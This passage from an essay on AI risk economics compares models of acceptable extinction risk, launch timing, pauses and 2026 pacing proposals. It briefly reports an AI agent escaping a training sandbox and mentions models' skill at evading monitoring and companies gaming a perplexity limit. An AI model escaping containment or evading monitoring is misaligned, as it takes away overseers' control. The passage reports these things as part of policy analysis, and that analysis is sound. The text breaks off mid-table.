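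This is some reason to take low values of γ seriously, but not a strong one. Many estimates of the value of life in poorer countries are American figures scaled down by income, so they aren't independent evidence of how that value changes with income. It is also hard to accept a rule by which we should choose certain extinction in exchange for ever-higher consumption.

All of this evidence also comes from people choosing among familiar goods at familiar incomes. Nobody has observed how much wellbeing a 55-fold rise in consumption would bring. A low ceiling on wellbeing would be plausible if the rise meant only more cars and bigger houses, but if AI made possible experiences that no one can buy today, the value of further consumption might fall more slowly than past choices suggest. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a related objection to models such as Jones's, arguing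 that an objective stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after AGI. For example, people might be rich but have no say in how their society is run. Counting that possibility would reduce the expected benefit and the acceptable risk.

Growiec and Prettner offer a different reason for considering a γ of 1 or less. A few company leaders may decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and their careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks. The leaders' γ may help predict what they will do, but it is the wrong one for deciding what would be best for the public, because other people would face the same chance of death without sharing the leaders' taste for risk.

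With Jones's value of life and 10% growth, the break-even risk of extinction is roughly 10% at γ = 1.5 and roughly 5% at γ = 2. The median AI researcher in the survey Jones cites gave a probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Two people who agree about the danger, the growth rate and the value of life could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about γ, and the existing evidence is too weak to settle that disagreement.

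## Do longer lives reverse the result?

The limit on how much extra income can add to wellbeing largely doesn't apply to extra years of life. Even a very rich person who lives one more year gains another full year of the wellbeing they already have.

Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change a person's chance of being alive in a given year. If m is the yearly risk of ordinary death and δ the yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks. An AI that cut the yearly risk of ordinary death by 0.5 percentage points and raised the yearly risk of extinction by 0.3 points would make each person more likely to survive.

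### Halving the death rate

In Jones's second model, 1% of people die each year without AI. He considers what happens if a successful AI cuts that to 0.5% and also speeds up growth.

| Risk aversion γ | Break-even risk with 10% growth only | With 10% growth and half the mortality | With infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 95% |
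| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Halving mortality lowers Jones's total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which changes the earlier calculation only slightly. With γ = 2, the highest possible yearly wellbeing of 7 is worth 7 / 0.015, or 467, instead of 350. The shortfall while consumption is still growing subtracts 1 / (0.015 + 0.10), or 9, leaving 458. A world without AI is still worth 325, and 1 − 325 / 458 is 29.0%.

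Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the same formula would give 26% at γ = 2 and 25% at γ = 3, so people who disagree about γ would accept almost the same risk.

Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, because Jones assumes the same death rate at every age. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so halving them at every age would add only about eight years to life. For someone with 40 years left, that gives a break-even risk of 8 / 48, or 17%. Discounting would lower the break-even risk further, since the extra years come last. The figures from Scott and colleagues for ten extra years gave only about 7%. Doubling life expectancy would take medicine that slows or reverses ageing.

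Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and a much lower discount rate, the limit is 3% if mortality stays the same and 91% if AI halves it. But he holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and much of the gain goes to people not yet born. In his alternative example, where the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, the limit is 50%.

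### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring the medical advances that Jones's result depends on. His simplest model, which produced the 97% limit given earlier, leaves out money. It tests only whether launching superintelligence now, rather than never, would raise the life expectancy of people alive today.

The 40 years an average person has left is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years is the inverse of the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year (1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400). If AI raised life expectancy by only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

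Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe. He instead compares humanity to the heart patient mentioned earlier, who can expect to live only several more months without the dangerous operation.

The arithmetic for surgery is similar to that for AI. A patient with six months left who could gain 20 years should accept a risk of death of up to 98%. But the average person alive today has decades to lose, and many people who would accept high-risk surgery at the end of their lives would refuse the same odds at 30. Surgery also endangers only the patient, who has usually agreed to it.

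Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. Bostrom allows for this by giving each year a quality weight, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. With yearly death rates of m₀ and m₁, the break-even risk becomes

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after launch | Each year half as good as now | Equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | No risk acceptable | 33% | 67% | 93% |
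| 1,400 years | 94% | 97% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Quality of life matters a great deal if AI adds 20 years to life, but hardly at all if it adds 1,360. Under Jones's assumptions, wealth alone could not make life twice as good. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise an average American's yearly wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which would lift the 33% limit to 43%. Doubling wellbeing would require other improvements, such as better health or new kinds of experience.

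### How much are distant years worth?

The 97% limit depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left. His later models use an estimate from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.74. With this estimate, people facing the go/no-go choice would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double their remaining years. The limit for 1,400 years falls only from 97% to 93%.

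Discounting has a much larger effect. The limit is 69% at a 1% discount rate, 44% at the 3% rate used earlier, and 32% at 5%. Including the diminishing value of longer lives lowers the limit at 3% to 35%.

Readers on the online forum LessWrong complained that the paper's figure of 1,400 years seemed arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of AI risk, because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. The exact number matters little if future years are discounted at a meaningful rate. At a 3% discount rate, replacing 1,400 years with an infinite life raises the limit only from 44% to 45%.

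With Bostrom's lifespans, 10% growth and a 1% discount rate on top of mortality, Jones's model gives a limit of 72% at γ = 2 and 70% at γ = 3. If AI can cure ageing, risk aversion about income hardly changes the limit, and the discount rate becomes one of the most important assumptions.

### If the cure might not come

Both models assume that a successful launch certainly brings longer lives. But an AI could be safe and still fail to cure ageing, or the treatments could take so long to develop that most people now alive would die first. If the cure follows a successful launch with probability q, and survivors otherwise live their usual 40 years, Bostrom's limit becomes

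1,360q / (1,360q + 40).

The table applies the same adjustment to the other cases. In the last row, growth rises to 10% whether or not mortality falls.

| What AI might bring | Break-even risk if the longer lives are certain | If their chance is 50% | If their chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, no discounting | 97% | 94% | 77% |
| 1,400 years of life, 3% discount rate | 44% | 28% | 7% |
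| 60 years of life, no discounting | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| Jones's halved mortality, γ = 2 | 29% | 19% | 8% |

In the first row, doubt about the cure makes little difference because even a 10% chance of 1,360 more years adds an average of 136 years. By the same arithmetic, a 1-in-300 chance of the cure would justify a 10% risk of killing everyone. Few people would accept that trade-off, which is a good reason to distrust the undiscounted average. In the other rows, a 10% chance of longer lives lowers the limit to between 5% and 8%, close to the limits Jones found for income alone.

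A launch could also turn out worse than death. One LessWrong commenter argued that a few powerful people might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If technology could extend healthy lives to 1,400 years, it could presumably make that servitude last as long. If such a life were as bad as the hoped-for one is good, each percentage point of its probability would cancel one percentage point of the good outcome's. A launch with a 50% chance of extinction, a 25% chance of the good outcome and a 25% chance of the bad one would then be worth nothing on average, which is worse than the 40 years of life people would have without it.

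Bostrom notes, however, that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. His limit applies to the risk of extinction, so the acceptable chance of losing control of the AI could be higher.

### A few very long lives

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter applied this to a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The 246 million or so survivors would live a total of 344 billion years, whereas without AI all 8.2 billion people would live a total of 328 billion. Launching would therefore be the better choice under the model, although almost everyone would find it monstrous.

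The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer this massacre to a 97% risk of extinction, since the survivors could rebuild. Anyone who finds the massacre unacceptable should therefore reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that AI would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and it doesn't account for how the years are distributed. He also suggested that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery also leaves some people with far longer lives than others, which egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance.

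The first reply is fair, and it means that a rise in average life expectancy can't settle the decision. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is weaker. It might apply to a government that declines to ban AI, but a company that launches a system it believes could kill everyone does more than let progress continue.

Unequal access to the cure creates a similar problem. Another commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might receive it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk for humanity as a whole would be about 1 in 80,000. The billionaires would still gain from a launch at any risk below 97%, while everyone else would face the danger without benefiting. If 10% of people received the cure, the break-even risk based on average life expectancy would again be 77%, the same as for a 10% chance that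 everyone received it. But the other 90% would have no reason to accept any risk. Bostrom notes that citizens of leading AI countries might benefit more than others, but leaves such differences out of the paper.

### What people want besides more years

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that the calculation leaves out much of what ordinary people care about. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand.

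Concern for children who are already alive changes the result less than one might expect, because they would share in the gains as well as the danger. Bostrom also argues that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents. He thinks these two effects roughly cancel out.

That does not cover the wish for humanity to continue. Suppose each person cares about this as much as about their own remaining life, so that extinction would be twice as bad for them. The limit then falls only from 97% to 94% without discounting, but from 44% to 28% at a 3% discount rate. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has left for possible future work. He also thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining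 it better.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), doubts that most people value very long lives nearly as much as the model assumes. He expects that the average person would reject as absurd even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, but cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, gives his guess some support. Hardly anyone signs up, although a 1% chance of waking up to another 1,400 years would add 14 years to life expectancy without risking the years one already has. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, and he blames the low demand on social obstacles and the break with one's former life. Many people may also not believe that it works.

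Some people think that a life of about 70 years is complete and that more years add little. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", the case for launching superintelligence depends mainly on improving lives and preventing early deaths. He thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value living past 800.

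Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population instead. When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform a decision, whoever ought to make it.

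Kulveit expects people to use the paper to argue for speeding up AI, and then to retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself the option of the same retreat. The paper considers only people alive today. In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this standpoint as the correct one overall, but that it might be "a component in a more plausible complex view". The paper's wording is less careful in places. Its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only from that standpoint.

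### Cures without superintelligence

The 40-year baseline assumes medicine will not cure ageing on its own. Several commenters thought that ordinary research, narrower AI systems or more intelligent human scientists might cure it. Bostrom models a large fall in death rates before superintelligence arrives, and he accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much later launch. But one critic pointed out that he never estimates how likely such treatments are.

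The 97% limit falls roughly in proportion to the average person's chance of living to receive the cure anyway. A 20% chance lowers it to 78%, a 50% chance to 49%, and a 90% chance to 10%.

Bostrom notes that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He also doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new drugs have to pass long clinical trials. The same trials could delay a cure discovered by superintelligence, unless it also found a much faster way to test one. Bostrom does think AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, in which case some of the extra years of life belong in the baseline.

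## Does waiting lose the benefits or only postpone them?

Extinction would destroy AI's benefits permanently, whereas a delay would deprive only the people who die before the benefits arrive or go without them in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His father missed the cure entirely, but the wait did not harm people who caught the disease once it was curable. A society therefore has much less at stake when choosing between AI now and AI later than when choosing between AI now and no AI at all.

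### The price of a year

About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of people alive. If a successful AI launch would end nearly all death, then 0.76% of the population would die during a one-year delay, while launching with a risk p of killing everyone would kill an expected share p. When the risk is low, the delay therefore benefits existing people only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.76 percentage points. When the risk is high, a smaller cut is enough, because many of those who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway. At a 50% risk, the required cut is about 0.38 points.

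If a risk shrinks by a tenth each year, it falls by two percentage points in the first year if it starts at 20%, but by only half a point if it starts at 5%. By this calculation, waiting another year is worthwhile at 20% but not at 5%.

Delay also postpones higher incomes. In Jones's second model, where AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay loses about 0.2% of the value of a future with AI if γ = 2, and 0.7% under log utility. Cutting the risk by 0.2 or 0.7 percentage points, respectively, would make up for the loss. Under the same assumptions, the break-even risk for building AI rather than never having it was 4.9% with γ = 2 and about 35% with log utility. Someone with γ = 2 could therefore accept a 4% risk if the alternative were never having AI, but still prefer to wait a year if that cut the risk to 3.5%.

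The calculation for lives leaves out the illness and poverty that AI could have relieved during the year, and the chance that another disaster strikes first. It also assumes that the cure for ageing arrives as soon as a launch succeeds. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing the cure, and people discounted future years at 3%, the required cut would drop from 0.76 points to about 0.13. The calculation also excludes future generations, whom a year's delay would hardly affect.

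### How long to wait

Bostrom turns this comparison into a model of the best launch date. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if the result is negative. To match life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, he sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. The formula then gives these delays:

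| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are in single digits, and only a high risk that falls slowly justifies a longer wait. The "None" in the 50% row means launching at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because a risk that falls by 1% a year falls too slowly to make waiting worthwhile.

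The formula also gives a stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). With safety progress of 10% a year, that is about 19%.

Much of this impatience comes from setting m₀ at 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual 0.76%. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time, whereas a constant rate spreads them from the first year onwards. The current death rate is the relevant one for a short delay, so the next table uses it to recalculate the stopping rule for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

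| Assumptions | Launch at, with 2.5% dying each year | Delay | Launch at, with 0.76% dying each year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 19% | 9 years | 6% | 20 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 11 years | 5% | 22 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 25% | 7 years | 16% | 11 years |

The delays in the last column are a little too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's finding that the best delay is usually under ten years looks less secure than his tests suggest, because they mostly vary the discount rate, quality of life and attitudes to risk.

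Discounting normally lengthens the wait, because distant years of life count for less. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But with 2.5% of people dying each year and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify no more than a 34% risk of dying in the launch, because those who died would lose that life.

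### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause comes from a version of the model in which safety research speeds up once developers have a finished AGI to study. He assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at the pre-AGI pace, and then very little. A month of delay therefore improves safety most just after the system is built. In many of his scenarios, developers should build AGI quickly and then hold back deployment for months or a few years.

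In a further version, developers don't know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%, and they run tests as safety work proceeds. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. One pass lowers the average from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, with no date fixed in advance. These tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

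This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured. The model also treats the AI as harmless until launch, which is doubtful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If studying a powerful system is dangerous, some safety work has to be done before the system exists, which makes hurrying through the early phase less attractive.

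### Binder's rule and Houlden's pauses

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. It is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the rate of those other catastrophes. Before then, waiting another year raises the chance that a launch succeeds by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance that humanity survives to launch.

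If the AI risk falls by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the rule is to wait until the AI risk is about 1%. Bostrom's formula gave 19% for the same rate of progress. The two formulas are almost the same, but the results differ because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed by its enemies, and cared only about its own survival, would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%.

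Houlden adds pauses to Jones's model of an AI that brings growth and a yearly risk of extinction. In one exercise, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises total welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27%, and the losses are about 0.4%.

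Pausing helps the least risk-averse societies most because they run the AI for longest. By Jones's rule, a society with γ = 2 would switch this AI off after about five years, so cutting the yearly risk by a tenth lowers its total risk by only half a percentage point. A society with log utility would run the AI for 80 years, so the same cut lowers its total risk by nearly four points.

Houlden also looked for the ideal length of pause if the yearly risk keeps falling while AI is off. The best length was five years in some cases, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years in others, which would lower it to 0.27%. In 2025 Houlden found that the code had missed some of the best solutions, and the corrected version recommends pausing in more cases. All these results assume that safety improves during the pause, which Houlden doubts would happen without investment in safety research.

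### Keeping the choice open

Because people can end a pause whenever they like but cannot undo an extinction, waiting has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open while more information arrives.

The invented world from earlier is worth 900 units without AI, 1,000 with it and nothing if everyone dies. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of being fatal, and a year of testing would reveal whether it is but lower the value of the world with AI to 996. Launching now is worth 950 units on average. Testing first is worth 0.95 × 996 + 0.05 × 900, or about 991, because people would launch only a safe AI. Testing therefore adds about 41 units, even though it doesn't make the AI any safer. If the chance of a fatal AI were 20%, launching now would be worth 800, never launching 900, and testing first about 977. Option value is therefore an argument against both a permanent ban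 and an immediate launch.

Real tests are less conclusive, and the deaths that occur during a year of waiting are also irreversible. But everyone else can still choose again the next year.

The results in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) also depend on learning and irreversibility. In their model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive but might cause serious damage through misuse. Society learns over time how great the danger is. If the damage occurs, sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, because it looks safer the longer no disaster occurs.

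Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress can strengthen the case for adopting a technology slowly. If the damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster can also do more harm, so the best pace of adoption is slower. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. A uniform rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

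The economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that society can learn while it waits. Some harms, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports his conclusion that slowing down makes no sense in those cases, because it delays the evidence along with the harm. Caution can also stifle useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

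Gans accepts that his argument is weaker if society can't reverse a deployment. Many ordinary harms can be corrected after people learn about them from using AI. For example, a firm can rehire workers. This approach doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Evidence about that risk has to come from tests, smaller accidents and less capable systems, and a delay helps address the risk only if it produces such evidence.

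### How a pause can backfire

The most familiar objection to waiting is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the launch may come almost as soon and be riskier. Bostrom thinks a pause is safest when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that needs no new controls and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most. Governments could impose a longer pause, though that could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries.

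An agreement between the main competitors would partly answer this. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Such a deal is hard to reach and could easily be broken, but even a short one would be useful if the safety gains come as early in a pause as he expects.

A second danger is what researchers call an overhang. Chips and training methods keep improving during a pause, so AI may leap ahead when the pause ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time does good. Governments might also lift the limits gradually, or never, which would avoid a sudden leap. The paper points out that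 almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Holding back a finished system, as Bostrom recommends, also creates one.

Waiting also prolongs exposure to other threats, including bioweapons and wars that existing AI makes more likely. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply just before AGI, they will probably rise, which would favour shorter pauses. But in his model, doubling the death rate makes the pauses only modestly shorter.

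A pause might also come too early or never end. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature. He compares studying the dangers of that year's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Bostrom warns that a pause might be extended each time a new launch date arrives, much as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. A pause loses its option value if nobody can end it. A fixed expiry date or a published safety test would help. Competition also makes an endless pause unlikely, unless one company or international body controls the technology.

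### Buying time in 2026

By late 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were arguing for slower progress. Amodei wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and expected that progress would "still seem fast". In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. In the timing models' terms, time alone doesn't lower p. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

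OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of this score had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This makes the matter more urgent, because if capabilities improve faster and safety research doesn't, researchers have to make more progress on safety in each month of delay.

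On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society set limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure. The proposal is closer to Bostrom's policy of launching on evidence than to a pause of fixed length. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

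Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming shared measures but seeing three drawbacks in perplexity. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the better perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped it first, even though o3 scored higher on a combined measure of ability (149 to 137).

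Companies could also cheat by worsening a model's score without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model never produces the letter Z, so it has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's third worry is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models the wrong aims. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track a model's abilities once all its training is finished, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could spend the time gained finding better ways to train models.

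Larsen and colleagues share most of these doubts but still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They would like the limit to also cover improvements in training methods, so that fewer unused improvements accumulate. They expect people to notice flagrant cheating and tighten the standard.

A limit of this kind leaves existing AI in use and delays only the gains that more capable systems could bring. If those gains included ending nearly all death, a six-month delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

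## Whose losses and gains should count?

Most of the limits on acceptable risk so far are based on the interests of people alive now, or on models that heavily discount later generations. Someone who cares as much about a person born a million years from now as about a neighbour will get very different limits.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom set out the case for counting possible future people in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

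Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses them all. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years, a hundredth of that time. For people alive today, by contrast, a cut of about 0.76 points would justify delaying by one year a launch that would end nearly all death, so a one-point cut would justify roughly 16 months.

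This argument supports building AI late and safely rather than never building it. If people could settle the galaxies only with the help of superintelligence, giving it up for good would lose nearly as much as extinction. Counting future people would then make both B and D enormous, and if the only choice were to build AI now or never, taking a very high risk could be justified.

It also requires adding up wellbeing across any number of people with little or no discounting. Giving each future person a smaller fixed weight makes little difference. Ten trillion lives a second for a billion years is about 3 × 10²⁹ lives. If each counted for a billionth of a billionth of a present life, they would still outweigh everyone now alive about 37 times over.

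### Does anyone lose by never being born?

Person-affecting views reject the argument by denying that failing to create a happy person is a loss to anybody. On these views, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody alive would survive long enough to enjoy the distant future, each person would lose about 40 years to sudden extinction, a loss in the same range as those from poverty and disease. But if present people had even a 1% chance of living to enjoy that future, they would have a great deal to gain from both safety and speed. His 2026 model of launch dates calculates the trade-off between the two.

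The strict version of this view counts only harm to particular people. But almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people are born. Suppose an AI launch made life in 200 years miserable but still worth living. Nobody born then could complain of being worse off, because without the launch they would not have existed. The strict view therefore implies that nothing was wrong with the launch, though most of us would disagree.

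Shulman and Thornley raise a political objection. Many people do not believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and a government that acted as if it would be would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. On Bostrom's lower estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would save about 3 × 10¹⁷ lives on average, nearly 40 million times the present population. No electorate would accept the sacrifices this could justify. Shulman and Thornley think the lives of present people are enough to justify large safety budgets, so governments don't need the argument from future generations.

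### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he shows that preventing extinction can be less valuable when the risk of it is high, because people saved from one disaster may soon die in another.

Suppose that every century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

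v(1 − r) / r.

If the risk r is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, adds f times the value v of one such century, whatever r is. Even removing this century's risk entirely would therefore add only one century's worth of value.

Thorstad also modeled cases in which later centuries are more valuable than ours because populations are larger or lives are better. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

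| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

People get astronomical values for surviving this century only if they are fairly optimistic about later risks. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk of catastrophe, surviving this one is worth five centuries in all. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about five years, compared with Bostrom's 10 million years.

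Cutting the risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk to 18% is worth 20 centuries, 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20% in later centuries. Thorstad calls the idea that the risk will fall sharply the time of perils hypothesis and considers it poorly supported. But even if it had only a 10% chance of being true, the cut would still be worth about two centuries on average.

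*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about uncertainty. The economist Nicholas Stern had used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity an expected 1,000 years. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high, and a risk of 0.01% gives 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two risks equally credible should expect 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year gives the same expectation, which is much closer to 0.01% than to Stern's 0.1%.

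The value of surviving the first launch of a superintelligence depends heavily on whether the danger ends there. Jones's second model and Bostrom's model both treat AI as a one-time risk. If a safely launched superintelligence also protected humanity from wars and pandemics, the time of perils hypothesis would be roughly right. If every new generation of AI brought another serious risk, Thorstad's arithmetic would apply, and surviving the first launch would be worth much less.

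### Why caring about the future can justify a 91% risk

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can make people much more cautious or much less. The effective discount rate is ρ − b + m, where ρ is the rate at which society discounts future wellbeing, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Births lower the effective rate because more people will be alive to enjoy later years, and deaths raise it. Jones calculated the limits for an AI that brings infinite consumption with ρ − b at 1% and at −0.45%.

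| Risk aversion γ | What AI brings | Break-even risk with ρ − b = 1% | With ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|
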